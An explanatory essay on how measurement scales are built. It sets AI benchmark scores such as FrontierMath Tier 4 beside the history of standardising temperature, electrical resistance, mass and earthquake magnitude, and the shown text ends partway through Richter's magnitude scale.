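# Standard measurement scales for AI capabilities, and what other sciences teach about building them

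## What makes a number a measurement?

A measurement scale is an agreed system for assigning numbers to a property, such as length or temperature, so that people using different instruments can compare their results. The field of artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed scale for models' capabilities, meaning which tasks they can do and how well. Developers and outside testers mostly publish scores on separate tests. A score on one test does not convert into a score on another, and the best models often come close to full marks within a year or two, so someone then has to write a harder test.

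Physicists, seismologists, doctors and psychologists also started with local, incompatible numbers and turned them, to different degrees, into scales their whole field could share. Several research groups now want to do the same for AI. To judge their proposals, we need some vocabulary from metrology, the science of measurement.

### Basic terms

Weighing flour in a kitchen illustrates most of that vocabulary. The *measurand* is the exact quantity the cook wants to know, which here is the mass of the flour without the bowl. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* officially defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured" (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the field's international vocabulary). The word "intended" matters because an instrument can respond to something slightly different. In JCGM's example, an engineer wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but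 measures it in a room at 23 °C. Steel expands as it warms, so the engineer must correct for the difference. A careful buyer of flour would likewise state how damp it may be, since flour absorbs water from the air.

A *unit* is the reference amount being counted, so 500 grams is 500 times the mass of one gram. In metrology, a *scale* is the ordered set of possible values together with the rule for assigning them. The rule needs at least one *fixed point*, a reference that other people can reproduce and that everyone assigns the same value. A familiar example is the freezing point of water, which is 0 on the Celsius scale. For mass, an empty pan gives zero, and until 2019 a particular metal cylinder defined the kilogram.

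*Calibration* establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the values of a standard. Suppose a cook puts a 500-gram reference weight on a kitchen scale and the display shows 503. The cook now knows to subtract about 3 grams from readings near that value. The correction may differ at 50 grams or 5 kilograms, so a proper calibration uses several weights.

The reference weight must itself be calibrated. Its manufacturer compared it with a more accurate weight, which a calibration laboratory had compared with a standard at a national institute, and the institute can relate its standard to the definition of the kilogram. Metrologists call an unbroken chain of comparisons like this, with a stated uncertainty at every link, *traceability*. It allows bakers in Lima and Oslo to mean the same thing by 500 grams.

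*Measurement uncertainty* is the spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured. Every comparison in the chain adds some uncertainty, and the kitchen scale adds more because it rounds to the nearest gram and its readings drift. A complete result therefore includes the uncertainty, as in "500 g, give or take 2 g", usually with a level of confidence such as 95%. If two bags differ by 1 g, a cook using that scale cannot tell which is heavier.

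### Scale types

Even a well-calibrated number supports only certain statements. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) set out the classification of scales that social science students still learn. Stevens, a psychologist, wrote it after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether it was possible to measure human sensation. He defined measurement, in the broadest sense, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and then asked what kind of rule lay behind each set of numbers.

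One test is to change the numbers and see which conclusions still hold. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to express length, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, so a conclusion about length should hold in both. The more ways there are to rewrite the numbers and keep the scale valid, the less information the numbers carry.

| Scale type | What the numbers establish | Changes that leave the scale intact | A statement that stays true | Example |
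|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap of labels | "These two players have different numbers" | Football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order, such as squaring positive values | "This mineral is harder than that one" | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a above zero | "It warmed as much today as it did yesterday" | Celsius temperature |
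| Ratio | Equal ratios, from a true zero | x′ = ax, with a above zero | "This bag weighs twice as much as that one" | Mass, length |

The types are cumulative: a ratio scale also gives equal differences, order and identity. A scale's type also affects whether its averages can be meaningfully compared. If one collector has minerals of hardness 1 and 6 and another has two of hardness 4, the averages are 3.5 and 4, so the second collection looks harder. Squaring every grade preserves the order, and so leaves an ordinal scale intact, but the averages become 18.5 and 16, and the first collection looks harder.

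Temperature shows the difference between interval scales and ratio scales. Water at 20 °C is not twice as hot as water at 10 °C, even though 20 is twice 10. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. A fact about the water cannot depend on the choice of scale, so the factor of two must come from where the Celsius scale puts its zero. Equal differences remain equal after conversion, so the steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Ratios of temperatures are meaningful only when measured from absolute zero, the lower limit of temperature, as on the kelvin scale. The two temperatures are 283.15 K and 293.15 K, so the warmer water is about 3.5% hotter.

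Stevens's table ruled out averaging scores from ordinal scales, but he conceded that psychologists routinely do it and often learn something from it. He asked mainly for caution about the conclusions. Statisticians have nevertheless objected to his scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticised its use as a guide in designing statistical software, arguing that this ignored both the original criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Their complaint is strongest against treating the types as rules for which calculations are allowed. It is still wrong to say that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C, and anyone who makes a claim about differences or ratios needs some evidence that the scale supports it.

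### Benchmark scores

The usual instrument in AI is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks used to score models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a demanding benchmark of original mathematics problems whose hardest group is called Tier 4. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model receives a problem, may reason at length and run Python code, and submits a short program that returns the answer. The score is the percentage of problems the model answers correctly.

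The score is literally a count, and Stevens placed counting first among the ratio scales. A model that solves 20 problems has solved twice as many as a model that solves 10. But readers of a benchmark usually want to know about the ability behind the count, and as a measure of ability the score has a weaker standing. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later version of the classification, from 1959, which lists raw scores and mineral hardness as examples of ordinal scales. It lists standard scores, which express a result by its distance from the average, among the interval scales, but with a question mark.

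Equal gains in a test score may not reflect equal gains in ability, because the score depends on how the problems are spaced in difficulty. If a model improves from 20% to 40% on a test of 100 problems, and the twenty newly solved problems were all only slightly harder than the ones it could already do, a small gain in ability could explain the rise. The next twenty might each need a technique the model lacks entirely, so going from 40% to 60% would take a far larger gain. Whoever writes the test decides this spacing by choosing the problems. Three models might score 20%, 40% and 60% on one test and 20%, 25% and 70% on another. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but the middle model is halfway between the others on the first test and close to the weakest on the second, and we can't tell from the scores which spacing is right. Psychometricians, who build tests of human abilities,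 use statistical models known as item response theory to estimate difficulty and ability together, though they dispute whether the result is a true interval scale.

A benchmark's measurand also includes the test conditions, just as the length of a steel rod has to be specified at a temperature. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, listed a score of 99.9% on this test. OpenAI had used its own harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and returns its actions, with two settings changed. The same model scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard harness, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). Both figures can be accurate because they were measured under different conditions, but "Astra's score on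 ARC-AGI-3" does not specify a measurand. The conditions also include how much computation a model may use. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt tenfold because models kept exceeding it, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Scores on a test this small have a large uncertainty. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 19% on Tier 4, give or take 6 points. It also ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice, once through the web app and once through Epoch AI's own software. The model solved six of 48 problems (13%) each time, but which six it solved depended a fair amount on chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight problems at least once, so it solved only four in both runs.

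### Saturation

A weighing scale that stops at 150 kilograms gives the same reading for loads of 160 and 200 kilograms. A benchmark has the same problem, called *saturation*, when strong models all score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath to address this problem. At the time, leading models had near-perfect scores on the older mathematics tests GSM-8k and MATH but solved less than 2% of FrontierMath's problems.

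Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, typically by spending some weeks on a small piece of research and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave 6.3% for the leading model a few days later, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private and uses for scoring. Most other leading models scored zero. The test was too hard for all of them, so it could not separate them either.

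In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 problems then in the scored set. It also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. At least one AI had now solved each problem in the tier, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, as 量子位 recalled. A later model can beat Astra's score by at most one problem, however much stronger it is.

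In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 faulty problems among the 50 in Tier 4 and removed another 7, which reduced the scored set from 48 problems to 41. The figures for 2025 and 2026 therefore come from two versions of the test. Changes of that size could not explain a rise of more than ninety points, but they could easily distort a comparison between models with closer scores.

### Construct validity

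A test can leave plenty of room for higher scores and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's national metrology institute. They complain that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and that their validity is even more doubtful. They distinguish the "mathematical reasoning" that people claim for a model from the accuracy on mathematics problems that the benchmark records. They also object that some published results lack error bars.

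On FrontierMath, a model can get the right answer without doing the mathematics a problem was meant to test. In 2025, OpenAI's models solved two Tier 4 problems contributed by the mathematician Jay Pantone. The solutions were valid, but Pantone noted that they relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The scoring rule gives a shortcut the same point as a derivation. When Astra solved the tier's last remaining problem, Pantone remarked that its approach was close to his own, which is evidence about the model's mathematics that the score alone could not provide.

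A test can also require abilities other than the one it is named for. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 significant unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. Translating a proof into Lean can be an enormous job. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to an earlier Erdős problem grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mostly because the argument relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised in Lean. A model may therefore fail this benchmark because it lacks the mathematical idea, or because it uses up the budget before it finishes formalising the idea.

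### What a shared scale could add

A shared scale would most immediately let people compare results across tests. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, where it solved 2 of the 68 problems. A reader who saw only the percentages might think they came from two very different models. Two tests can also rank the same models differently. OpenAI lists Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) but behind it on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge (57.2% to 65.0%). Anyone building a shared scale would have to place the difficulty of both tests on one line, or give good reason to think that the tests draw on separate abilities and need separate scales.

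Comparing scores over time is harder because the benchmarks keep changing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Doroshenko, who compiles benchmark results in a newsletter, lists the same model at 58.54% on the corrected version. A graph that combined the two versions would show a gain of about twenty points, even though the model was the same. Physicists had a similar problem when one kind of thermometer reached the end of its range and another had to take over, so they compared the two where their ranges overlapped. Two versions of a benchmark can be compared in a similar way, using models that have scores on both.

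Thresholds depend on agreement even more than comparisons do. OpenAI states that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI both defined the threshold and judged whether its model met it, and another developer can use "Critical" for a different level of skill. A weight limit on a bridge works because the driver, the engineer and the court all mean the same thing by a tonne. A law that imposed duties on models above some level of capability would need a value that developers, testers and regulators interpret the same way, and a rule for models when measurement uncertainty leaves it unclear which side of the threshold they fall on.

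## How did physicists agree on their units?

A driver and a bridge engineer mean the same thing by a tonne because governments, laboratories and manufacturers have worked for more than two centuries to standardize it. This process differed between quantities. Thermometer makers had to work out what they were measuring while they measured it. Electricians had a good theory of resistance early on but argued over which object should serve as the standard for the unit. For length and mass, much of the difficulty came after the units were agreed, when laboratories had to keep many national standards consistent with each other.

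### Temperature

In the seventeenth century, each workshop marked its thermometers to its own standard, and the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that makers did this "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture slides on the 2004 book of that name by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, quotes the complaint and lists fixed points that people tried, including a candle flame, the first night frost, melting butter, blood heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory.

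A trustworthy thermometer needs fixed points, but checking whether something like butter always melts at the same temperature requires a thermometer. In Chang's account, people started from bodily sensation, which roughly distinguishes hotter from colder. They then used a *thermoscope*, a tube of fluid that expands with warmth but has no numbers on it. It agreed with sensation well enough that people could trust it to some extent and use it to correct sensation. For example, if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives a single reading. A thermoscope can only rank temperatures, but that is enough to test possible fixed points. It shows that melting ice brings the fluid back to the same level each time and that a summer's day does not.

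By the later eighteenth century many thermometer makers used the freezing and boiling points of water, but the boiling point proved unreliable. According to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026), the boiling points marked on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to fix this. It recommended a standard air pressure, since water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls, and told users to immerse the whole thermometer so that the mercury in the stem was as warm as that in the bulb.

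The temperature of boiling water also depended on how hard it boiled. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, found a difference of more than a degree between water that had just begun to boil and water boiling hard. He suspected that dissolved air was the cause, and spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. Without the air, the water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. In 1812 the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100.000 °C in a metal vessel but at 101.232 °C in a glass one.

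Henry Cavendish, a member of the committee, proposed the practical solution of hanging the thermometer in the steam above the water. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100 °C even when the water beneath it was boiling at more than 105 °C. Chang concludes that where no dependable fixed point exists in nature, scientists have to make one. The experimenters were also lucky that ordinary air is dusty and that nobody had thought to filter it, because, as John Aitken showed in the 1880s, steam free of dust can cool below its normal condensing temperature without turning to water.

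Two good fixed points still left the space between them open. The slides from NYU reproduce Chang's figures for thermometers filled with different liquids, all set to 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the mercury thermometer reads 50 in a bath, the alcohol one reads 44. The two thermometers rank baths in the same order, but the gaps between their readings differ. Two benchmarks can likewise rank the same models in the same order with different gaps between the scores.

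Choosing between the liquids is circular, a difficulty Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement (from the Greek word for law). We want to know a quantity X, temperature, but can observe only a quantity Y, the height of a liquid. To infer X from Y, we need a law, X = f(Y). To test that law, we would already have to know X, which we have no other way of finding.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing water. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should settle halfway between them, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton, working from a different theory of heat, thought the true temperature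 of such mixtures must be higher than De Luc's figure, and René-Just Haüy, working from a third, thought it must be lower. The choice of thermometer therefore depended on a theory of heat that nobody could test without a thermometer.

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, made progress in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied details of their construction. He called this property comparability. He wasn't trying to prove that any thermometer was true, but two mercury thermometers that give different readings in the same bath can't both be right. He compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass, and when an air thermometer read 350 °C, one of them read 360.5 °C and another 354 °C. He then filled two air thermometers with air at quite different densities, and their readings stayed within 0.3 °C of each other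 up to about 340 °C.

This is good evidence against mercury at high temperatures and weaker evidence for air, because instruments of one type can agree with each other and still be wrong. When Regnault compared an air thermometer with one that used another gas, the readings differed by almost 3 °C near 320 °C. His air thermometer also contained a mercury thermometer, which he used to correct for the small amount of air in the connecting tubes. This was acceptable because the correction was small and mercury was not far off at those temperatures. Regnault's test could also have been inconclusive, since several types might have passed and disagreed with each other, or every type might have failed.

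Extending the scale downwards required the same kind of judgement. When Cavendish designed an experiment to find the freezing point of mercury, he had to assume that the metal kept contracting regularly until it froze. Claude Pouillet later checked these low temperatures with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into a voltage. The methods all gave about −40 °C, close to the modern value of −38.8 °C. Granados Mateo notes that none of the instruments could securely establish the result alone, and that the case for it depended on their agreement.

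William Thomson, the Scottish physicist who became Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any substance. He started from an imaginary heat engine described by Sadi Carnot, which takes in heat at a high temperature, gives some out at a low temperature and does work without friction or other losses. Its efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. Thomson's definition of 1848 made every degree worth the same amount of work from a unit of heat. In 1854, after James Joule had convinced him that engines convert heat into work, he replaced it with a simpler rule:

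T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat the engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. If an ideal engine takes in 400 joules and gives out 300, the two temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, so if the cold side is at 300 kelvins, the hot side is at 400. The rule gives the temperature scale a true zero and makes it a ratio scale.

Thomson could not choose between the two definitions on theory alone. Both scales can be set to 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, but they differ at other temperatures. According to figures that NYU reproduces from Chang, a body at 200 °C by the air thermometer is at about 180 on the 1848 scale and about 200.2 on the 1854 scale. Thomson picked the later definition partly because Joule had pointed out that it would nearly match the air thermometer, the instrument that the theory later justified.

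No one can build Carnot's engine, so Thomson and Joule needed another way to connect the definition with real thermometers. They forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, while most real gases cool slightly, and the amount of cooling indicates how far the gas departs from the ideal. From this they calculated corrections to the air thermometer of 0.04 °C at 40 °C and 0.41 °C at 300 °C. They had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the method was still circular, but this matters little because the corrections are small. An experimenter can apply them, recalculate the cooling with the corrected thermometer and derive better corrections, as Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier did later in the century. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better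 one to correct the first.

Thermometry still combines an abstract definition with a practical scale. Since 2019 the definition of the kelvin has fixed the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to the energy of moving particles, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Measuring temperature directly from this definition is slow and difficult, so most laboratories use the International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90). It assigns values to fixed points, such as 419.527 °C for freezing zinc and 961.78 °C for freezing silver, and prescribes the instrument and formula to use between them. For much of the range the instrument is a platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. The boiling point of water, which De Luc laboured over, is no longer a fixed point, and on ITS-90 it is about 99.974 °C at standard pressure.

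### Electrical resistance

Georg Ohm worked out in the 1820s that the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage across it. The wire's resistance determines how much current a given voltage will drive, but electricians had no common unit for measuring it. British engineers expressed resistance in miles of copper wire, the French in kilometres of iron wire and the Germans in miles of iron wire, according to IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Standardisation of the OHM*. A mile of wire is a poor standard because its resistance depends on the purity of the metal.

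Operators of overhead telegraph lines could manage with rough methods. The historian Hunt explains in *To Rule the Waves* that undersea cables required more accurate measurement, because manufacturers had to check the quality of the copper and engineers had to locate faults from the shore. Suppose a cable has a resistance of 10 ohms per mile and its insulation fails at sea. If an engineer on land measures 2,300 ohms up to the leak, the repair ship should search about 230 miles out (in practice the engineer must also allow for the resistance of the leak itself). The first Atlantic cable failed in 1858 after a month in use, and the government-funded inquiry that followed added to the pressure for reliable units.

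In 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on electrical standards at Thomson's suggestion. Both he and the committee's secretary, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, had a stake in the cable business. James Clerk Maxwell joined a year later. The committee wanted a unit of resistance that was metric, stable, convenient in size and consistent with the units of energy, so that one ampere flowing through one ohm for one second would produce exactly one joule of heat. The German physicist Wilhelm Weber had already published a system of this kind, in which resistance has the dimensions of a velocity. His unit of resistance was far too small for telegraph work, so the committee multiplied it by ten million, which made the resistance of a mile of ordinary telegraph wire about 10 ohms. The committee's successors also sized the volt to suit commerce. As Jayson (2015)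 points out in *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*, they chose the multiple closest to the voltage of the Daniell cell, the standard telegraph battery.

Next, someone had to find out which piece of wire had a resistance of one unit. Thomson designed an apparatus in which a coil of wire spins around a small hanging magnet. As the coil turns in the Earth's magnetic field, a current flows in it and turns the magnet by an angle that depends on the coil's speed, dimensions and resistance. An experimenter who measures the angle and knows the speed and dimensions can calculate the resistance. Jenkin turned the coil and Maxwell took the readings. In February 1865 Jenkin announced that anyone could buy a boxed copy of the resulting standard for £2 10s.

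In 1860 Werner von Siemens, the German engineer and telegraph manufacturer, had proposed a rival unit, the resistance of a column of pure mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section at 0 °C. Any well-equipped laboratory could make one without sending to London. The committee considered it along with the various wire standards, as Grant and Thompson describe in *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*. Siemens's unit was reproducible but, unlike the British unit, had no simple relation to energy. Establishing the British unit, however, required a very difficult measurement. *On the specific resistance of mercury*, a paper of 1883, put the British coils at 0.9865 of their intended value, or about 1.4% too small, though it noted that other experimenters had found quite different figures. It still advised against abandoning the British unit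 yet, because a slightly wrong standard that many people share is useful.

The two units differed by only about 5%. But if a factory rated a cable at 10 Siemens units per mile and the engineer on shore read the figure as ohms, the search for the fault in the example above would start about eleven miles from the right place. By 1881, different countries had a total of 12 units of voltage, 10 of current and 15 of resistance.

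That year about 250 delegates from 28 countries met in Paris for the first international congress of electricians. *History of the electrical units* (Borvon, 2012) reproduces the recollections of the congress's secretary, the French physicist Eleuthère Mascart. British scientists wanted units derived from mechanics, and German engineers wanted a practical standard. The committee's discussion became so confused that the chairman ended it early. Thomson then invited Mascart, Siemens and several leading German physicists to dinner at a hotel. After much hesitation, Siemens conceded on condition that the text described the system as "for practical use", and Mascart wrote out the agreement in pencil on the piano. Mascart gave much of the credit to Siemens's brother William, who lived in Britain and belonged to its scientific circles.

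Mascart had a part in the success he describes, but the congress's resolutions match his account of the bargain. The British got the definition of the ohm. The Germans got a column of mercury as its physical standard, with an international commission to work out how long the column should be. France, the host, got the names. The unit of current, which the British had called the weber, became the ampere, and the unit of charge became the coulomb.

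Settling the details took another thirty years, according to *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* (Silsbee, 1949), the official American history. The commission set the column at 106 centimetres, and a congress in Chicago changed it to 106.3 in 1893. The congress also mistakenly gave the ohm, the ampere and the volt separate physical standards, though Ohm's law fixes any one of them once the other two are known. With three independent standards, one volt across one ohm might drive slightly more or less than one ampere. A conference in London in 1908 removed the conflict by deriving the volt from the other two.

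By 1910, Germany, Britain and the United States had founded national standards laboratories. That year, their representatives and a French colleague carried standard coils and cells to Washington to compare them. The German and British values for the ohm differed by 10 parts in a million. Less than thirty years earlier, the industry had used fifteen different units of resistance. The new system began on 1 January 1911, and over the next 37 years some countries' units drifted by nearly 0.01% from the average.

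The work on the ohm also helped physics. Electrical theory at the time had two sets of units, one based on the force between charges and the other on the force between currents. The ratio between them is a velocity, and Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had found in 1856 that it was close to the speed of light. Maxwell measured it again after his work for the committee, and the result, in Hunt's account, long provided some of the best experimental evidence that light is an electromagnetic wave. The benefit to the cable industry is harder to isolate. A lasting Atlantic cable went into service in 1866, a year after the first standard coils went on sale, but the cable itself was also better by then. Hunt (2020) argues more generally in *Units and Standards* that without shared standards it was almost impossible to carry accurate electrical knowledge from one testing room to another.

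### The metre and the kilogram

Before the Revolution, weights and measures in France varied from town to town. The reformers of the 1790s wanted units that belonged to no country, so they based the metre on the size of the Earth, making it one ten-millionth of the way from the North Pole to the equator. For the gram, they chose the mass of water that fills a cube with one-centimetre sides. These definitions were hard to use in everyday trade, so in 1799 they adopted a platinum bar as the standard metre and a platinum cylinder as the standard kilogram. Later surveys showed that the bar did not quite match the distance it was based on. The authorities kept it anyway, because people needed a stable standard more than an exact match to the Earth.

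Seventeen countries signed the Metre Convention in Paris on 20 May 1875. The treaty created a General Conference on Weights and Measures, where member states vote on the units; a committee of experts, which prepares the decisions; and a permanent laboratory near Paris, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Britain, then the leading industrial power, did not join until 1884, according to *Redefinition of the SI*. In 1889 the first General Conference approved new platinum-iridium prototypes, and member states received copies. The system did not include electrical units until much later. In 1960 the General Conference combined the metre, kilogram, second, ampere and other units into the International System of Units (SI).

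The prototype kilogram was a metal cylinder, which could gain or lose atoms. BIPM kept it in a vault with several copies and occasionally compared them. Over about a century, their masses drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms, or 5 parts in 100 million. No one could tell whether the prototype had become lighter or the copies heavier. The prototype weighed exactly one kilogram by definition, so if it lost atoms, the mass of everything else, measured in kilograms, increased.

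The metre no longer had this problem. Since 1983 it has been defined as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so any laboratory with a good clock and a laser can reproduce it. To redefine the kilogram, physicists first had to measure the Planck constant, a fundamental constant of quantum physics, accurately enough that the new definition would not disturb existing weights. Jayson (2015) gave the target as an uncertainty of less than 1 part in 100 million. The revised SI came into force on 20 May 2019 and fixed the Planck constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Muddeen (2020), in *Electrical Engineering and the New SI Definitions*, writes that the revision most affects how the kilogram is realised in practice. One way to realise it is with a Kibble balance, which holds up a weight with an electromagnet and determines the mass from very precise electrical measurements.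 Another is to count the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon.

These definitions now support ordinary engineering. A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from how long radio signals take to arrive, so a timing error of one millionth of a second produces a distance error of about 300 metres. The system depends on atomic clocks that keep the same second. In 2013, the primary clock of the United States had an uncertainty of less than one second in 100 million years.

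### Checking that laboratories agree

A definition does not guarantee that two laboratories will get the same answer when they apply it. In 1999 the directors of the national metrology institutes signed a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each accepts the others' calibration certificates on the strength of published evidence. The evidence comes largely from *key comparisons*. One laboratory organises the exercise and sends a stable object, such as a resistor or a weight, to the others in turn. Each measures it and reports a value with an uncertainty. The organisers then combine the results into a reference value and publish how far each laboratory is from it:

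dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref

Here xᵢ is the value from laboratory i and x_ref is the reference value. Suppose the reference value for a resistor is 100.0000 ohms. A laboratory that reported 100.0003, give or take 0.0005, agrees with the reference value within its stated uncertainty. One that reported 100.0009, give or take 0.0004, has either made an error, which it has to find, or claimed too much precision, in which case it has to state a larger uncertainty. Other institutes also review each laboratory's claims about what it can measure and how well, and BIPM publishes the accepted claims in an open database. Not every country takes part in every comparison. Regional groups run their own, and laboratories that take part in both link the two sets of results.

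For a manufacturer, this means that one country can accept a calibration done in another without repeating it. The comparisons also reveal problems that a definition alone would hide. After 2019, the first comparison of independent realisations of the new kilogram showed more disagreement than the laboratories' stated uncertainties could explain. Since 2021, the institutes have used an agreed "consensus value" for everyday calibrations to keep their kilograms consistent while they look for the causes.

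### Provisional scales and the theory behind them

In thermometry, useful scales came before the theory that justified them. Makers used the freezing and boiling points of water by the early eighteenth century, Regnault tested his air thermometers in the 1840s, and Thomson gave his final definition in 1854. Historians disagree about when the readings became a true quantity. In *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, Sherry (2011) gives most of the credit to the chemist Joseph Black, whose work on heat around 1760 let people distinguish thermometers from thermoscopes. Even by that early date, people had been putting numbers on thermometers for decades.

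Electricity followed a different order, with Ohm's law and Weber's system both coming before the committee's first coil. The coil was provisional, and engineers used it for years while its exact relation to the theory remained in doubt. For mass, merchants and scientists relied on a metal cylinder for more than two centuries before anyone could replace it with a constant of nature.

In these cases, physicists could work first and justify their methods later partly because the phenomena follow simple laws. Pure mercury has the same resistance in Berlin as in London. Gay-Lussac and Dalton found in 1802 that different gases expand by nearly the same fraction when they warm by the same amount. If gases had differed from one another as much as liquids do, Regnault's test might have produced no clear winner, and Thomson would have had no common behaviour to correct towards an ideal.

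Some psychologists argue from the history of temperature that no attribute was ever "born quantitative", so their own scales of depression or reading ability may one day become quantitative, as the thermometer's did. The psychologist Joel Michell replies that temperature proves little about other cases, since "it does not follow that all concepts admitting degrees are quantitative". Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, finds that Michell's arguments do not refute the optimists, but that the optimists still have to prove their case. Physicists made the case for temperature over a long period by relating it to other quantities, learning to shield their instruments from air pressure and differences between flasks, and making predictions from the readings that turned out to be approximately right.

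## How do fields manage when nature supplies no unit?

Pure mercury gives every laboratory the same resistance, but many properties that people need to measure have no such substance or law behind them. One example is the hardness of metal. How well a steel resists a point pressed into it depends on its stiffness, its strength and how much it toughens as it deforms, and no theory combines these into one quantity. Metalworkers therefore let the test define the property. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, raises the force, lowers it again, and measures how many millimetres deeper the cone now sits (h):

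HRC = 100 − h / 0.002

A cone that ends 0.08 mm deeper gives a hardness of 60. A machine that uses a steel ball or a different force measures on a different scale, and the conversion tables between scales hold only for particular kinds of metal. Standards laboratories maintain each scale by specifying the shape of the cone and the timing of every step, and by supplying test blocks of known hardness.

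Seismologists, makers of biological medicines, diabetes laboratories and computer manufacturers also built scales on a procedure, a stored sample or a convention. All of them later had to replace that original basis, and some kept more of the old scale than others.

### Earthquakes

Before 1935 seismologists mostly compared earthquakes by *intensity*, a grade for how strongly the shaking affected people and buildings at a particular place. An earthquake has different intensities in different places, and one in an empty desert may have none on record. *An Instrumental Earthquake Magnitude Scale* (Richter, 1935) proposed a single number for the shock itself, called its *magnitude*. Richter worked in southern California, where many earthquakes start in almost unpopulated districts or under the sea.

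Seven stations in the region had seismographs of the same design. The height of the trace they drew fell with distance from the earthquake, and Richter assumed that the ratio between two earthquakes' traces was the same at every distance. If one earthquake draws a trace of 5 mm at 75 km and 2 mm at 200 km, then another that draws 15 mm at 75 km should draw 6 mm at 200 km. He plotted the earthquakes of January 1932, found that their curves were roughly parallel on a logarithmic scale, and merged them into one table for a standard earthquake that would draw a trace of 0.001 mm at 100 km. The magnitude of any other earthquake compares its trace with the table:

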